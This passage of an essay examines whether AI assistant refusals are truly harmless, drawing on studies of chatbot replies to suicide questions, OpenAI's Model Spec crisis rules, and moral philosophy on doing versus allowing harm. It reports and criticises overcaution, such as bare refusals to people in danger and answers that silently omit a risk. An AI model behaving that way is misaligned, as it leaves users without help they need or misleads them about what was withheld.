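When the new models did give unsafe answers, the answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the researchers rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

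These results are good evidence that a partial answer can be more useful than a refusal without being more dangerous. On malicious requests, the automated grader rated the experimental model's helpfulness more than one point higher on average, on a four-point scale. Part of that increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and general safety advice the second lowest.

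None of the tests measured whether users realised that an answer was incomplete. The paper's main example is reassuring, because GPT-5's reply to the engineering-style question about fireworks identified the details it wouldn't provide, explained why, and then suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment. But the description of a safe completion requires only general information within the policy, and doesn't require the model to mention what it has left out.

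Other researchers have tried to improve refusals without hiding them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method meant to add an explanation and constructive alternatives to a refusal, instead of replacing the refusal with safe content.

### The same answer with the gap marked

OpenAI's policy for GPT-5 allows only a broad overview of commonly known methods when someone asks how car thieves work. Suppose the owner of an expensive car asks an assistant how thieves steal that kind of car and what he should do about it. The assistant knows of four methods. Three are common knowledge, but the policy forbids explaining the fourth, a recent technique that bypasses the key.

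The assistant could leave out the fourth method silently:

> Thieves often tow these cars away, steal the keys from the house, or use a device that relays the signal from a key left near the front door. You can guard against this by fitting a tow alarm, hiding your keys, and storing them in a pouch that blocks the signal.

Every sentence is true or sensible. But the owner asked how to protect his car, so he will probably conclude that these three steps deal with the main risks. He may buy the pouch and the alarm and decide against a steering lock, which would have helped against the fourth method.

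The assistant could instead give the same answer and add:

> I've left out one other method because the details would help thieves. These steps won't stop it, but a good steering lock makes it harder.

| | Gap hidden | Gap marked |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | None | None |
| What the owner probably believes | He has dealt with the main risks | One risk remains, and a steering lock helps |
| By the Supreme Court's definition | A half-truth | Not a half-truth |
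| By OpenAI's definition of a lie of omission | Probably a lie of omission | An open refusal of one part |

The first answer may still meet the standard of non-deception, because the assistant left out the method to keep it from thieves, not to make the owner feel safe. But an assistant that can foresee the owner's mistake and prevent it with two sentences has a weak excuse for not doing so. The second answer also shows that the owner needs to know only that his protection is incomplete and what to do about it, not the dangerous details.

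Saying that the answer leaves out a method reveals that another method exists, but this is nearly harmless here because a thief would learn very little from it. When the existence of something is itself the secret, the assistant can't be so specific about what it left out. It could add a standard note to every answer about car theft, saying that it always leaves out some methods. That would work like a uniform refusal, but it would tell the owner less about his own car.

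A user can also ask, "Is that everything?" An assistant that has left something out would be lying if it said yes, so an honest one has to admit the omission or decline to answer. Langevoort discusses a similar idea, in which the SEC would make executives certify that they have not knowingly left out required information. A company that hid a known threat would then have made a false statement. But a car owner who thinks he got a complete answer has no reason to ask, so the assistant should say, without being asked, that it left something out.

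### Whether an assistant owes its user a duty to tell

Having to say that an answer leaves something out is a modest requirement. A tax adviser owes her client more, because she must mention a valuable exemption even if he has never heard of it and asks only where to sign. If assistants have a similar duty, some of their silences are as deceptive as hers would be if she didn't mention the exemption.

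Many conversations with assistants have the features that led the Wisconsin judges to favour disclosure. The assistant often knows something the user doesn't, the user can't see what is missing, and he may be about to spend money or sign a contract on a mistaken assumption. Developers also encourage people to rely on their products. OpenAI promises that people should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information" from ChatGPT and its other consumer products. On Carson's account, such a promise can make silently withholding the information deceptive.

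The main counterargument is that an assistant often doesn't work for the user. A tax adviser has agreed to act for her client and mustn't take instructions from someone with opposing interests. OpenAI's models give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, so an airline's assistant is more like the airline's sales staff than the passenger's lawyer, and people don't expect sales staff to mention that a rival is cheaper.

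A general duty to tell would also be difficult to define. An adviser knows her client's circumstances, while an assistant may know only one sentence about the person it is helping. If it had to mention everything that might matter, the useful information would be hard to find among the warnings. The duty would also need limits to protect other people's interests. For example, a stranger who asks a clinic's assistant about a man on its patient list has no claim to the answer, even if it would greatly change the stranger's understanding.

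The duty should therefore depend on the assistant's role. A company that sells an assistant as a tax adviser leads its customers to expect it to tell them what a human adviser would. A shop's assistant has a much narrower duty, but it still must not tell half-truths about the goods. A general-purpose assistant falls between the two, and its duty should grow as the user explains more of his situation and relies on it more.

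Even an adviser with a full duty to disclose can refuse without deceiving anyone if she refuses openly. A client who hears "There is another exemption, but I won't tell you what it is" knows to ask someone else. But if he can't find anyone in time, he pays tax he didn't owe because his adviser failed to do her job. Her refusal was honest, but it is hard to say she merely failed to help him.

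## Refusing a person in danger

If refusing can do harm without revealing anything, it is most likely to do so when people ask an assistant about suicide, overdoses or abuse. There is usually no third person's secret to protect, and the information withheld could save the person asking. Someone who has taken the wrong tablets may not have time to look for help elsewhere, as a client could if a tax adviser openly withheld information about an exemption.

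### How often chatbots decline questions about suicide

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), a RAND-led team, compared chatbots with clinicians in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They wrote 30 questions, ranging from requests for statistics to requests for instructions. Thirteen psychiatrists and psychologists rated each question on a five-point scale for the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves.

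In October 2024, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times. Two of the researchers sorted the 9,000 replies. They counted a reply as direct if it gave specific information, and as indirect if the chatbot refused, deflected or gave only generalities. The table shows how often each chatbot did not answer directly, using figures reported by Petrova (2025) in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*.

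| Clinicians' rating of the question | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| High risk | 22% | 31% | 80% |
| Very high risk | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three chatbots avoided answering the most dangerous questions directly. For questions between the extremes of risk, ChatGPT's replies had little to do with the clinicians' ratings. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* reports that ChatGPT directly answered 73% of low-risk questions and 78% of high-risk ones. It often answered questions about how lethal a method was, but was reluctant to name online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. A person in danger who asked both kinds of question might have learned how lethal a method was without learning where to find help online.

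The clinicians rated only what could happen if a chatbot answered, so the study can show that some refusals were unnecessary, but not whether any did harm.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three later OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2) and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. The figures again show how often the models did not answer directly.

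| Clinicians' rating of the question | The three GPT-5 models | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 0% | 95% |
| Low risk | 7–11% | 73% |
| Medium risk | 31–38% | 82% |
| High risk | 21–66% | 100% |
| Very high risk | 86–100% | 100% |

OpenAI's models had mostly stopped declining low-risk questions, although GPT-5.1 answered one of the very-high-risk questions 81% of the time. Ash declined nearly all the questions that the clinicians thought safest to answer. Stamatis and colleagues present Ash's low rate of direct answers as a sign of safety, and four of the six work for the company that makes it. Although a mental health chatbot may have good reason to turn a question about statistics back to the person asking, a test that checks only answers for danger will always favour the chatbot that answers least.

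### What people do after a refusal

In recent tests, chatbots have almost never turned a suicidal person away without suggesting where to get help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Every chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply.

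The simulated user then declined the help up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the user first declined, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending it through all ten. Although Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was declining help.

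Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help asked what was stopping them. A chatbot that answers every message with the same phone number may help the user little more than a refusal would. A practitioner quoted in *Practitioner Perspectives on the Uses of Generative AI Chatbots* complained after watching a demonstration that "all he [the user] was left with was a phone number".

People who have received flat refusals describe them as painful or useless. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a young person who had tried several AI therapy products said the products would not continue a conversation about self-injury, "and sometimes I need to talk about it". A chatbot's reply to someone who discloses abuse can be little better than a refusal. When a social worker testing the chatbot Wysa for *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health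 Support* told it about being abused, it suggested a grounding exercise, a technique for calming down.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals to rate the likely effects of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. The average rating was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term, so they expected refusals to be slightly harmful at first and roughly neutral later. The professionals gave slightly higher ratings than the users. The participants were rating written scenarios, which the researchers took from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly post bad experiences. Only 13 of the users had experienced such a refusal themselves.

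Ni and Yang (2025) named the problem "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*. They argue that when a warm chatbot suddenly refuses because of a safety rule, a distressed person can feel rejected, ashamed and less willing to seek help again. Their main example is one anonymous post on the social network RedNote, and they describe the paper as a framework for future research rather than a body of evidence.

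None of these studies tracked whether people called a helpline, went to hospital or hurt themselves after an assistant refused to answer them. OpenAI's own figures don't measure these outcomes either. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related replies following the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%, but a reply can follow the rules without helping the person who receives it.

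Related evidence suggests that referrals help less than they appear to. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide then called it. People with more severe symptoms also tend to be less willing to seek help. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis, and found that they did so because they couldn't reach a professional or were afraid of burdening someone. A chatbot that refers such a person to a professional or a friend may be suggesting options they have already ruled out.

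Stamatis and colleagues also reviewed 20,000 real conversations with Ash and found three about self-injury in which neither the chatbot nor its separate warning system offered crisis resources. The user in one of them later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away after talking to Ash. The usual scoring, which counts referrals, would record that conversation as a failure. This is a single report on the company's own product, but it does describe what happened to a user.

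### OpenAI's rules for a person in danger

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec does not treat refusing as a safe default in conversations about mental health. Under the spec, a model should acknowledge what the user feels, avoid judging or diagnosing, and point to help where appropriate. It "should never change or quit the conversation".

OpenAI gives the example of a user who says they might kill themselves. The approved reply expresses sympathy, encourages them to contact someone they trust, and gives two crisis lines. OpenAI marks three other replies as violations. One begins "I don't feel comfortable talking about this" and changes the subject. Another offers cheerful reassurance. The third says "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and gives a crisis line, so even a refusal with a referral can be a violation.

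The model must still refuse some things, such as requests for suicide methods. In the approved reply to such a request, the model declines in one clause, offers crisis resources, and ends by inviting the user to talk about what has been going on.

Under another rule, which covers physical danger more generally and which OpenAI places at root level, a model should "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm". In one example, the model is watching a live video of a kitchen when dark smoke begins to rise from an unattended pan. OpenAI treats saying nothing as a violation, even though nobody has asked the model anything.

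The rule also limits what the model says. If a user smells gas, the model should suggest leaving, ventilating if that is safe, and calling the emergency services or the gas company. A more detailed list of instructions, which includes unplugging the stove, breaks the rule because bad advice could injure somebody. It is not always clear how much advice the rule allows. OpenAI approves a reply recommending "professional guidance" to a user who asks how to work a chainsaw. It rejects almost the same sentence as a reply to a user who asks about their grip on a kitchen knife, because the sentence "refuses to be helpful". Presumably OpenAI thinks a short answer is safe only for the knife, since a chainsaw is more dangerous and takes more skill.

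Two features of the document weaken these rules. The ban on quitting the conversation is only a user-level rule, so a developer can override it. A bank could presumably tell its assistant to discuss only accounts, although the root-level rule would still require the assistant to direct a customer who has taken an overdose to emergency help. The document also defaults to inaction when root-level rules conflict, which is hard to apply if inaction would itself break one of them.

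OpenAI's release notes for the document's December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to the crisis rules for adults. The December update added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, a model that sees a credible risk should intervene early and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult.

### Doing harm and allowing it

A defender of the refusal argument can reply that OpenAI has classified a duty to help as a matter of safety. The pan is burning whether or not the model answers, so on this view an assistant that stays silent has only failed to prevent harm to the cook, not caused it. Askell and colleagues drew much the same distinction in 2021.

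Many philosophers think the distinction between killing someone and letting them die matters. In "Killing and Letting Die" (1984), Philippa Foot compares two rescues. In one, you are driving to save five people from the tide and have to leave someone else to die elsewhere. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. Five people are saved and one dies in each case, but most people think you may leave the one person to die and may not run over the person on the road.

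James Rachels argued in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975) that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but the child slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones only let the child die, yet he seems no better than Smith. Critics reply that both men are so wicked that we can't see a smaller difference between them, and that a distinction can matter in some cases without mattering in all.

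Neither side does much to justify an assistant that refuses a person in danger. Foot's driver has a reason to leave the one person, because five others would drown if the driver stopped. An assistant can tell someone to call a poison centre without abandoning anybody else. Its position is closer to that of the passer-by in Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone thinks the passer-by is obliged to save the child, even though it means getting muddy clothes.

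But you can believe that walking on is terribly wrong and still think the passer-by has failed to rescue the child, not harmed the child. The defender can then admit that refusing to answer someone in danger is wrong and still call it harmless.

### Worse off than what?

On a different account of harm, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it, regardless of whether somebody acted or stood by. If an assistant's answer would have saved a person, then on this account its refusal harmed them, and the third premise of the refusal argument is false.

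The account counts too many things as harms. Ben Bradley, in "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), imagines that Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but it is odd to say that Batman has harmed him. If every failure to provide a benefit were a harm, an assistant would harm a student by declining to write a poem.

Whether a refusal leaves someone worse off can depend on whether we compare it with getting an answer or with never having consulted the assistant. Robin and the student are worse off only by the first comparison. A person in danger can be worse off by both, if asking the assistant delayed them or discouraged them from asking somebody else.

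American law uses something like the second comparison. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), knowing that a stranger needs help does not by itself create a duty to give it. But someone who takes charge of a helpless person and then stops helping can be liable for the resulting injuries if stopping leaves the person worse off than before.

In the New York case *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), a woman fell ill in a department store. According to the complaint, the staff took her to the store's infirmary and left her there for six hours without medical care, and she died. The store had no duty to help her at first. But the judge reasoned that if the staff had left her on the shop floor, some bystander would have called an ambulance. By taking her away from other people and then neglecting her, they removed the help she would have had.

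A chatbot rarely takes charge of anyone in the legal sense, since the user can stop chatting and call someone. But like a person who has been taken charge of, the user may give up other help. Somebody who spends an hour at night telling a sympathetic chatbot about a crisis is not spending it with a helpline or a friend. If the chatbot then says that it can't continue, they have lost that hour and may not want to start again with a stranger. Ni and Yang point out that therapists regard ending treatment suddenly, with no transition, as abandonment. They accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, but think that users can come to depend on it in a similar way.

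By this standard, the harm comes from how the conversation began as well as how it ended. An assistant would have harmed the user much less if it had said at the start that it couldn't discuss self-harm and told them where to find someone who could.

### An accidental double dose

Suppose a 70-year-old woman who lives alone takes a slow-release heart tablet at nine in the evening, forgets, and takes another at ten. She feels well and asks an assistant whether she can just go to bed.

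> **Bare refusal:** I can't help with medical questions.

> **Refusal with a referral:** I can't advise you about doses. Please call a poison centre now, even though you feel well. In the US, the number is 1-800-222-1222.

> **Answer:** Please don't go to bed yet. Feeling well isn't much reassurance, because a slow-release tablet can take hours to have its full effect. Call a poison centre now with the packet in your hand (in the US, 1-800-222-1222). They will ask for the medicine's name and strength, and when you took each tablet. If you feel faint, confused or short of breath, call an ambulance. Don't take another dose until they tell you when.

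All three replies are honest. She asked whether she could go to bed, and the bare refusal gives her no reason to think the matter is urgent, so she might go. The referral contains the most useful instruction. The answer also gives the reason for it, which matters because the way she feels suggests the opposite.

An invented example shows the difference between two kinds of loss. Of 1,000 people in her situation, 30 need treatment, and everyone who calls the poison centre gets the right care.

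| What happens | Share who call | People who need treatment and don't get it |
|---|---|---|
| They never consult an assistant | 60% | 12 |
| Bare refusal | 50% | 15 |
| Refusal with a referral | 80% | 6 |
| Answer | 90% | 3 |

Compared with answering, the bare refusal leaves 12 more people untreated. Nine of them would have gone untreated if the assistant had never existed, so they have missed a benefit. The other three would have called if they hadn't asked the assistant first, and they are worse off for having used it. In general, if A is how well people fare with an answer, R with a refusal and N with no assistant at all, the loss from refusing is

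A − R = (A − N) + (N − R).

The first part is help withheld. The second part, when positive, is harm even by a fairly narrow standard, because the assistant has left people worse off than it found them. Its size depends on whether a refusal makes people less likely to call, which nobody has measured. If the share of people who call stayed at 60% after a bare refusal, the second part would be zero. If the refusal alarmed more people into calling, the second part would be negative, and refusing would do some good.

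Answering can also be harmful, by any definition, if the assistant wrongly tells someone to go to bed. With these figures, answering would be no better than the referral if about one answer in nine was wrongly reassuring and nobody who got such an answer called a poison centre. A developer with an unreliable model therefore has a good case for a referral but hardly any for a bare refusal, because "call a poison centre" is very unlikely to be bad advice.

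The assistant can't be sure that the second tablet was an accident. The answer is suitable either way, since it directs her to a poison centre and contains nothing that would help someone take a fatal dose. If she asked what dose would be fatal, the assistant should decline to say, but still tell her whom to call and keep talking to her.

Every honest reply would have hurt the dying father, but the reply that helps the woman with the heart tablets is both honest and harmless. Her case therefore casts doubt on the premise that an assistant can always be honest and harmless by refusing, but it doesn't prove that the two conflict.

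### Whether this is only lost helpfulness

The simplest defence is that the bare refusal was unhelpful, perhaps disgracefully so, but harmless. This saves the third premise by stipulating what counts as harm. If an assistant harms people only through what it contributes, not through what it leaves undone, then most refusals are harmless by definition, and even a study showing that refusals had led to a thousand deaths would not count against the premise.

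The definition must be precise even to serve its defenders' purpose. When an assistant refuses to explain how to build a bomb, it protects someone the user might kill with a bomb the assistant would never have touched. Harmlessness must therefore rule out contributing to harm that somebody else chooses to do, but not failing to prevent harm that is already on its way. This distinction is coherent, and the law draws a similar one between an accomplice and a bystander.

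Defined this way, harmlessness protects strangers from dangerous users, and users from bad advice and insults, but it doesn't protect the woman with the heart tablets. An assistant could respond with only a refusal to everyone who reported an overdose, a fire or a violent partner, and still count as perfectly harmless.

The refusal argument lets developers trade helpfulness against other goals. If the woman's safety counts as helpfulness, a developer may treat it like the quality of a poem or the speed of a reply and sacrifice it for fewer complaints or less legal risk. A developer could avoid that by ruling that some kinds of help must never be traded away. But the assistant would then have an absolute duty that it can break by refusing, and it would no longer be reassuring that refusing sacrifices only helpfulness.

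However, if harmlessness covered every failure to help, no assistant could satisfy it, and it would be useless as a firm rule. Developers need some boundary between unhelpful and harmful, and the cases here suggest that a refusal crosses it in two situations. The first is when the assistant leaves people worse off than if they had never asked, as the department store did. The second is when it knows that someone is in serious and immediate danger and withholds a warning that would take almost no effort and endanger nobody else.

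The first uses only the ordinary idea of harm, but it needs evidence that doesn't yet exist. The second is easier to dispute because it counts only some omissions as harms, though OpenAI's rules already make roughly the same distinction. Under those rules, a model that detects a pan catching fire and gives no warning breaks a rule of the same rank as the one against helping a user build a bomb.
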